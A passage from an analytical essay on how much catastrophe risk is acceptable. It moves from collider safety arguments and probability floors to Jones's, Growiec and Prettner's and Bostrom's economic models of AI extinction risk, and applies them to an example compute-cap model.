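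The argument is strongest for a change in the state of empty space. About 10^47 comparable natural collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. If none of the natural collisions caused a disaster, the chance that RHIC would cause one is at most about 2 × 10^(−36).

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. Jaffe and colleagues based their argument on the survival of the Moon, which has plenty of iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Since the Moon still exists, cosmic rays hitting it have not made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there. The strength of this evidence depends on which collisions resemble RHIC's.

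| Collisions on the Moon taken as comparable | Highest chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energies of an older collider programme | 2 × 10^(−11) |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 10^(−5) |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the older energies | 2 × 10^(−6) |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | No useful limit |

Because a cosmic ray hits the Moon at enormous speed, a strangelet it made would usually be moving fast and would break up against other nuclei. Two beams meeting head-on, however, can leave their products almost at rest. If RHIC produced only slow strangelets, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

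Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. These collisions sometimes leave slow products, which would drift into the gas that forms stars. A star containing a dangerous strangelet would explode, and astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy every thousand years. This rate puts the chance of catastrophe below 2 × 10^(−8) over RHIC's ten years. Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet that lasted a second, for example, could start growing in a laboratory but would decay long before it reached a star.

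Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole planned programme of collisions about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun. Speed matters here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth while one made at the LHC stayed behind. They therefore gave several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Tiny black holes should decay at once. If they did not, most would have an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped even the fast ones long ago. If they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would have been dense enough to stop them, and those stars still exist.

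Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) points out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because every observer lives on a planet that has survived, however often planets are destroyed. Evidence from other planets and stars mostly avoids this bias. For disasters that would also have destroyed us, the paper instead uses the Earth's late formation, reasoning that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on older planets. It puts the annual risk from colliders below 10^(−12). Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the argument from the Earth's age. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting any given time is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the rate.

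### Multiplying the risk by the lives at stake

Kent mainly objects that physicists called these limits reassuring without considering how many people would die. He multiplies each limit by a world population of six billion. Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 × 10^(−8) then allows up to 120 expected deaths, and a limit of 10^(−5) based on the Moon allows 60,000. Kent is sure that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replies that societies are usually averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

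Some of the reassurances were also wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit is about 2 × 10^(−9) a year, so over 500 million years it allows for one dangerous strangelet on average. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers dropped that phrase after Kent objected, but he understands that the government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version.

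Kent then looks for a consistent standard. British rules for nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of an event that would kill about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an event that would kill everyone alive gives a limit of about 10^(−15) a year. He also tries counting the 10^17 people who might live during the next billion years, which lowers the limit to 10^(−22).

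These standards don't account for an experiment's possible benefits, as Kent partly concedes. He replies that benefits may justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and that physicists had claimed the risk was negligible. He also stresses that the published figures are upper limits. They are consistent with no risk at all, which current theory predicts.

Some people at the laboratories had suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, about 10^(−9) a year. Kent sees no reason why one danger should excuse another that is easily avoidable. His argument also holds in the example model, where adding a constant background risk does not change the best cap.

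Under his approach, which is close to the opposite of a floor, the acceptable probability falls as the number of lives rises, so no probability is small enough for every possible loss. If planners required the total probability in the thin-tailed version of the example model to be at most 10^(−15), the cap would have to be 14 steps down, at 10^12 FLOP. In the fat-tailed version, even a total ban would not meet this requirement.

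### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the authors of its safety review, spoke at a conference of less than 10^(−40). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report can give only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

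P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

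Physicists have also made such mistakes when lives were at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The RHIC collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored survivorship bias in the evidence.

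Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and they wanted more analysis before the LHC started.

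That last probability is the weak part of their case. Most flaws in a safety proof don't make the activity any less safe, and the flaw in RHIC's proof doesn't seem to have done so. Their formula is a good reason to reject 10^(−40), but it doesn't show the risk was anywhere near one in a million.

Several independent arguments can lower the risk. If three arguments each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. The first two LHC arguments are less independent. Ellis and colleagues note that a black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics that would make it decay. The argument from dense stars covers the case in which both are wrong.

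### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed solving the St Petersburg gamble by ignoring small probabilities, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) revives the idea. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who maximise expected utility can otherwise end up poor and close to death for a prize they will almost certainly never win. Nicholas Smith had similarly proposed in 2014 that a rational person may ignore outcomes below some small probability. Either rule blocks fanaticism, as long as the probability threshold stays fixed while the stakes grow.

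Regulators already ignore some risks that fall below a floor, such as a pollutant that gives each person less than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has argued that a fully rational regulator would not use such floors. In his view, the only possible excuse for them is that real regulators have limited time and attention, and even then it is unclear which floors this would justify. A floor for each person also ignores how many people are exposed. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 300 million people means 300 expected deaths. Extinction would kill everyone in the same event, so there is no obvious reason to apply a threshold meant for one person's cancer risk to humanity's risk of extinction.

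A more basic problem is that people can divide one risk into many. Suppose an AI treaty permits any training run with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and developers carry out 10,000 runs, each with a chance of 5 × 10^(−7). Every run passes. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one run causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 5 × 10^(−7))^10,000 ≈ 0.5%.

If D is a million, the expected loss is about 5,000 units, which the treaty counts as zero. To keep the total risk below one in a million, each of the 10,000 runs would need a risk below 10^(−10). Regulators could instead apply the floor to all the runs together, but they would have to decide whether "all" meant one company's runs, one year's runs or every run there will ever be. The risk of a single event can be divided in the same way. If a catastrophe has a total probability of 1% and could begin in ten million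 equally likely ways, each way has a probability of one in a billion.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) compares several versions of the proposal and finds problems with each. One of the most serious is the money pump, a series of trades that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a dangerous algorithm leaks. If it does, a contractor will install a safeguard that removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe. The planners could instead have the contractor pay them one unit of money if the algorithm leaks. Before the outcome is known, the risk is 1 in 2 million, which is below a floor of one in a million, so they ignore it and pay a small fee to swap the safeguard for the money. If the algorithm then leaks, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000, so they pay another fee to swap back. They end up with the original safeguard, minus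 two fees. If the algorithm doesn't leak, they have still lost the first fee.

Planners could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan made in advance, but they would sometimes have to ignore a danger that was now well above the floor. Kosonen also considers cases in which many people each ignore their own tiny effect and together cause an outcome they all wanted to avoid. Developers who each judge only their own training runs could be in that position.

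Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a different argument, based on the quality of the estimates, that there are sometimes good reasons to treat a very small probability as zero. This is more persuasive than a fixed floor, but it would not remove the worst number in the example model, the 1-in-4,400 chance of catastrophe at a million FLOP. That number has almost no support, yet it is too large for any ordinary floor to exclude. Weitzman's objection that the answer depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff also still applies.

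Probability floors threaten concern about extinction in general less than they may seem to. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Ignoring them also does not undermine the case for a first cut in the compute cap, because that cut removes a risk of several percentage points in both versions of the example model.

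### A floor in the example model

Suppose the example model stays the same except that planners ignore a catastrophe once its total probability under a cap is one in a million or less. In the thin-tailed version, the probability is 0.1 × 10^(−d), which reaches that level at d = 5. In the fat-tailed version, it is 0.1 / (1 + d)², which would reach that level only at d = 315. But a total ban comes at d = 26, where the probability is still about 1 in 7,300.

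| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Thin tail, no floor | Thin tail, with floor | Fat tail, no floor | Fat tail, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.4 steps down | 2.4 steps down | 4.8 steps down | 4.8 steps down |
| 10^6 | 5.4 | 5 | Total ban | Total ban |
| 10^9 | 8.4 | 5 | Total ban | Total ban |
| Infinite | No answer | 5 | No answer | No answer |

With a thin tail, the cap never needs to go below 10^21 FLOP, however large D is. The floor works even for an infinite loss, because it brings the counted probability to exactly zero. But the thin-tailed version already gave moderate caps for most values of D without the floor. The floor changes nothing in the fat-tailed version, which is the one that leads to a ban.

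The floor can also make a cap stricter. With D at 200,000, the thin-tailed optimum is 4.7 steps down without a floor and 5 with one. Tightening the cap by the last third of a step roughly halves a risk of two in a million, but under the rule that risk counts as eliminated.

Raising the floor until it affects the fat-tailed version is unattractive. A floor of 1 in 1,000 would stop the cap at nine steps, or 10^17 FLOP, but it would require ignoring a 0.1% chance of extinction.

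Planners might instead ignore any tightening that reduces the risk by less than one in a million, but the cap would then depend on how finely they divided the steps. In the fat-tailed version, every whole step reduces the risk by more than that, so they would continue to a total ban if D were large enough. If they tightened the cap by a hundredth of a step at a time, they would stop after the equivalent of 11.6 whole steps, and with thousandths they would stop after 4.8.

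The thin-tailed result is also less secure if the planners might be wrong about the tail. Suppose they give the thin tail a 99.9% chance and the fat-tailed formula 0.1%. The combined probability then reaches one in a million at nine steps instead of five, and a very large D puts the cap at 10^17 FLOP instead of 10^21. The floor prevents a very low cap only if the planners are more than 99% sure that the tail is thin. At 99%, the combined probability never reaches the floor, and a D above about 10 million leads to a total ban.

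### What could play the part of cosmic rays

No theory of AI predicts zero risk in the way that physics does for the colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster with the warnings that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper argues that decision-makers often have no alternative to rough expert judgement. It also describes the probabilities claimed for AI as "very far from tiny". A floor is therefore no reason to reject a cap, and affects only how low the cap should be.

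The cosmic-ray argument works because cosmic rays have already produced such collisions far more often than people plan to. The closest equivalent for AI is past training runs, but there have been far fewer of these than there are likely to be in future. Epoch AI counts 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, none of which caused a catastrophe. If the runs are treated as similar and independent, this record rules out a risk much above 1% per run at 95% confidence. A risk low enough to fit the record could still make disaster nearly certain over the next 10,000 runs. Showing that the risk per run is below one in a million would take about three million harmless runs.

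Past runs also have a version of the slow-strangelet problem. A model trained next year with 10^23 FLOP may use better algorithms than any of those 324, so their record may not apply to it. The bias that Tegmark and Bostrom describe is also present, because nobody would be left to count a run that had caused extinction. They say that their limit does not cover dangers from new technology.

The record is much better at very low compute, where computers have run countless million-operation programs without harm, although few of these were attempts to train an AI. Ord and colleagues also address the worry that no act can be proved perfectly safe. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The same reasoning applies to million-operation programs, which gives planners a reason to set the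 risk from them to zero, however large D is. A floor of one in a million could not do this in the fat-tailed version.

Between those programs and today's large models, people would have to produce the evidence deliberately. Developers could train models just under a proposed cap with the best methods available, give them tools and plenty of time to reason, and test whether they can do anything dangerous. It would help to have one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it, a practice described in Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Using accidents that leave survivors also avoids the bias Tegmark and Bostrom describe. Kent also recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone does the calculation, and including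 experts with no stake in the result. For an AI treaty, that means settling the limit before a developer has a model it wants to train.

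## Jones's model of AI growth and extinction

Giving up advanced AI could cost far more than canceling a particle collider, because AI might raise living standards faster than any earlier technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* the following year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. His answers range from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending mainly on whether utility has an upper bound.

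### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, each year of running an AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% and carries a small probability δ of killing everyone. A social planner chooses the number of years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume e^(gT) times as much as today forever.

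Let v be the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. One more year of AI costs δ × v in expected lives and adds g in consumption, so the planner should stop once

v = g / δ.

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and average consumption to be about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, since they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying.

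How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones calls γ and Weitzman called η. With an annual risk of 1%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, this takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. The planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years, with a 33% total chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% total chance of extinction.

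Jones chose the 1% annual extinction risk for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, the planner should stop using the AI when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner should never start, even under logarithmic utility.

Poorer people have more to gain from taking the risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of only 2.5. At an annual risk of 2%, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, with a 10% chance of extinction, while the average American would refuse to start it. Countries could therefore disagree about a compute cap even if they agreed about the danger.

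The simpler model assumes no growth without AI, so it overstates what people lose by stopping AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With utility close to logarithmic and an annual risk of 1%, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. The extension also considers a six-month pause for safety research that lowers the later annual risk by 5% or 10%. In most of its cases, the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the added safety, but the pause is worthwhile in some cases where γ is low.

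### The cutoff for a one-time risk

Jones's second model is closer to a choice between a total ban and no cap at all. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at the start. Extinction has a utility of zero. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with an AI that turns out well, the planner should develop AI when

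(1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

To calculate welfare, Jones uses the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, and he chooses it so that v is 6 today. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/c. He discounts future years at 2%, which combines 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) with a mortality rate of 1%. Adding up all future years then gives

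U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and for an AI that also halves mortality.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
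| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones's July 2025 slides give a cutoff of "2% or less" for both higher values of γ. That matches the last row of the working paper's results, but the paper gives 4.9% for a γ of 2.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

When γ is above 1, utility cannot rise above ū, however much people consume. With γ at 2, AI can raise total welfare through consumption by at most 25 units, from 325 to 350. Extinction would take away all 325. The planner can therefore accept only a small risk, even for infinite wealth. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity", and this is nearly true in his figures for the higher values of γ.

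If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound. A singularity is then infinitely good, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ, which economists also use more often.

An upper bound on utility limits the possible gain from AI but not the possible loss from extinction, which depends on whether utility also has a lower bound. The singularity case shows the effect of each bound separately.

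| | Extinction has a finite cost | Extinction has an infinite cost |
|---|---|---|
| Utility bounded above (γ = 2) | Accept a risk of up to 7.1% | Accept no risk |
| Utility not bounded above (γ = 1) | Accept any risk below 100% | No answer, because the calculation contains ∞ − ∞ |

The dismal theorem depends on the lower end of the utility function, where utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones uses the same type of function but gives extinction a utility of zero, so his model never approaches that end and extinction is a finite loss. The planner's caution therefore comes entirely from the upper bound on utility. Bounding utility can move a planner towards a ban, as Jones's bound on gains does, or away from one, as the bound on losses did when it loosened the cap in the earlier rerun of the example model. Jones's bound also makes the planner timid in Beckstead and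 Thomas's sense, since no gain, however large, can justify a risk above the cutoff.

Jones's utility function, 7 − 1/c, is Weitzman's 1/c_min − 1/C with c_min, the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, set at one seventh. But Weitzman let the value of life, v, grow without limit, while Jones takes it from data on what Americans will pay for safety. If γ is 2, Jones's cutoff for a singularity is 1 / (2 + 2v). Raising v from 6 to 100 lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 0.5%, and a v of 1,000 lowers it to 0.05%. Weitzman's complaint that the answer depends on where the analyst puts the bound therefore applies here too, but economists can at least try to measure v.

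One seventh of average US consumption is about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that, and few of them would say they would be no worse off dead. The function is therefore a bad guide to how poor people value their lives, and their governments would also have to sign a treaty on compute.

### When AI also lengthens lives

Suppose that an AI safe enough to spare humanity also halves the mortality rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls to 1.5%, and with γ at 2, welfare with AI becomes

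7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458.

Longer lives raise the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%, because extra consumption soon brings utility close to its upper bound, while each extra year of life adds almost 7 more units. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings a singularity but no change in mortality, because the future lost to extinction now counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also gives an example in which the number of births each year is constant instead. If each person then lives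 twice as long, a utilitarian who does not discount the future should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

This result depends on the assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. That assumption also matters for Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, and Jones acknowledges that many people would reject it. Someone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing, should use a lower cutoff.

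The loss from a compute cap is also smaller than the gain in the table. Models below the cap can still help find new medicines, so the cap would give up only the years of life that depend on larger training runs.

### A tolerance of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter conclusion with a similar model. Their planner has a risk aversion of 2 and discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth to 30%. This planner should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. With logarithmic utility instead, the planner would accept a 45% risk.

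Their limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's because they place a much higher value on a year of life. Their utility function for a risk aversion of 2 is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their published results fit a starting C of about 47,000. At that level, people already have almost all the utility they could ever have, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Starting C at 7 instead, with everything else unchanged, lowers the value of a year of life to Jones's figure of 6 years of consumption and raises the tolerable risk to 7.8%.

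The figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore deserves little weight, but the broader finding that some planners should forgo transformative AI still holds after the correction. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the probability of extinction at about 10–25%, which is above 7.8%.

If planners applied the stricter figure and required the total probability of catastrophe in the example model to be at most 1 in 100,000, the cap in the thin-tailed version would be four steps lower, at 10^22 FLOP. In the fat-tailed version, even a total ban would not meet that limit.

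Discounting can make the same planner seem reckless. At a discount rate of 3% a year, certain extinction 379 years after AI takes over is about as bad as an immediate 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction, so the planner would accept either. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the risk of extinction is a reason to discount the future. The more likely people think extinction is, the less they gain from investing to prevent it. A large background risk loosened the best cap in the example model for a related reason.

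### Households that would veto AI

Losses short of extinction can also lead people to reject AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a household that risks losing its share of the economy. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and AI agents wrote the rest of the paper. In the paper's numerical example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50%. There is a 70% chance that the household's share of consumption rises from 70% to 100%. Otherwise its share halves, and its consumption falls by 25%. The household can veto AI development by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption.

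With a risk aversion of 10, the household vetoes AI even though the good outcome is more than twice as likely as the bad one. Leaving extinction aside, if present utility is −1, the good outcome raises it almost to its upper bound of zero, a gain of about 1, while the bad outcome lowers it to about −13, a loss of about 12. With a risk aversion of 2, the gain is 0.53 and the loss 0.33, so the gamble is worth taking. If the cost of the veto is also left out, the gamble stops being worth taking at a risk aversion of about 5.

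The veto is not evidence on whether extinction risk justifies a cap. The paper sets the utility of extinction at zero, as Jones does, but omits the constant ū that makes life worth living. Without it, everyone alive has negative utility, so extinction counts as an improvement, and a higher chance of it makes the household less likely to veto AI. Chen writes in the preface that the veto proposition is incorrect as it stands and holds only without extinction risk. The household's problem is that it cannot buy shares in privately owned AI companies to offset its losses. Government transfers could fix this without limiting compute.

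### Spending on safety

Jones later turned from whether to develop AI to how much to spend on making it safer. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he starts from the fact that US agencies value a statistical life at $10 million. Average consumption in 2023 was about $56,000, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. By this measure, people should give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% chance of death, provided that the spending eliminates that risk.

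He assumes that spending a share x of income changes the risk of extinction to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If δ₀ is 0.5% instead, the best share is 8.3%.

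Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If people also care about a future population as large as the present one, the best share in the main case rises to 29.5%.

The exponential term in Jones's formula makes the removable risk thin-tailed, and the part that money cannot remove is a background risk. Spending stays moderate mainly because each further percent of income is more painful to give up, while the expected loss that money can prevent is less than one year's consumption. The thin tail is not the cause, since replacing the exponential with an inverse square that starts falling at the same rate lowers the best share of income to spend only slightly, from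 15.8% to about 13.5%.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount is far above current spending. He also explained that AI companies don't slow down by themselves because each expects the others to continue regardless of what it does, and may believe that it is safer than the others. This is an argument for an agreement that binds all of them, such as a compute cap, but not for any particular level of the cap.

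### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the benefit to the United States alone exceeds the cost. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

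The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weak point, because Shulman and Thornley defend it as plausible but do not derive it from data. They think 0.5 is a better estimate.

Many longtermists argue for such measures because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or pay researchers to stay away from technologies that pose only a very small danger. Voters would not put up with this for long. Shulman and Thornley therefore propose that governments follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis and also spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Even $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for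 refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

They also argue that this limited policy would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as the extreme one, because the best measures come first and each makes the next less useful. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first probability and removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. An early-warning system then halves the second probability but removes only another 0.25 points.

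Each measure in this example removes a fixed share of the remaining risk (half), as does each step in the thin-tailed version of the example model (nine tenths). If the risk from AI has a fat tail, later measures still remove a useful amount of risk, and the gap between the limited policy and the extreme one is much wider. In that case, leaving out future generations may not be enough to avoid overshooting.

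### Extinction worth 180 years of consumption

Jones's value of life can be used to test this in the example model. Suppose that extinction costs 180 years of consumption and each tenfold step down in the cap costs 1% of one year's consumption. D is then 180 / 0.01, or 18,000, and nothing else in the model changes.

The best cap is 3.6 steps down in the thin-tailed version, at about 10^22.4 FLOP, and 14.3 steps down in the fat-tailed version, at about 10^11.7 FLOP, which a phone can perform in about a second. As with Weitzman's figure of 200 years of income, the fat-tailed loss is finite, and it counts only people now alive, but it still puts the cap close to zero.

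The exact position of the fat-tailed optimum matters little. Total expected loss is 22.0 units at the optimum, 24.9 with a cap at 10^16 FLOP, and 28.5 under a total ban. The difference between the best cap and a ban is worth less than a month's consumption.

The assumed cost of each step matters much more. In the calculation, each step lowers consumption by 1% for a single year, but a treaty could hold consumption down for as long as it lasts. The next table extends that cost to ten years and to 40 years, roughly the remaining life of the average American. It ignores discounting and assumes the model's probabilities cover the whole life of the treaty.

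| How long each step costs 1% of consumption | D | Best cap, thin tail | Best cap, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18,000 | 3.6 steps down (10^22.4 FLOP) | 14.3 steps down (10^11.7 FLOP) |
| 10 years | 1,800 | 2.6 steps down (10^23.4 FLOP) | 6.1 steps down (10^19.9 FLOP) |
| 40 years | 450 | 2.0 steps down (10^24 FLOP) | 3.5 steps down (10^22.5 FLOP) |

Jones's growth model supports the higher estimates of the loss from a cap. With γ at 2, AI that raises growth to 10% adds welfare worth 16.7 years of present consumption, whereas the one-year calculation values everything lost under a total ban at 26% of one year's consumption. If a ban loses all 16.7 years, and the loss is spread evenly over the 26 steps, each step loses about 0.64 years. Extinction loses 325 years in the same model, so D, the ratio of the extinction loss to the loss per step, is about 507. The best cap is 2.1 steps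 down with a thin tail and 3.7 steps down, or about 10^22.3 FLOP, with a fat one.

At that cost per step, the fat-tailed version leads to a total ban only if extinction costs more than about 63,000 years of present consumption, nearly 200 times Jones's figure.

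## Bostrom's comparison of AI risk with the risk of delay

In Jones's model, people should accept more extinction risk if AI also lengthens their lives. Bostrom (2026) bases an entire argument on this benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might cure disease and reverse ageing.

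Bostrom compares building such an AI to heart surgery on a patient who otherwise has only months to live. The operation may kill the patient at once, but waiting is dangerous too, and success brings many more years of better health. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some writers use.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

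(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

In the general form, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better for people now alive if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%. If AI adds only 20 years of life and does not improve its quality, the cutoff falls to 33%, close to the 29% that Jones found for an AI that halves mortality. The 97% cutoff is therefore so high mainly because it assumes 1,400 years of life.

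The simple rule also gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as one next year. Discounting the future at 3% a year adds 0.03 to both death rates in the formula, which lowers the cutoff to 44%. Under the rule, a coin toss that either doubles a person's remaining years or kills them at once is also a fair bet, though Bostrom notes that few people would take it. His later models include a risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life, a figure from health economics. Adding that to the simple rule would lower the cutoff only to 93%.

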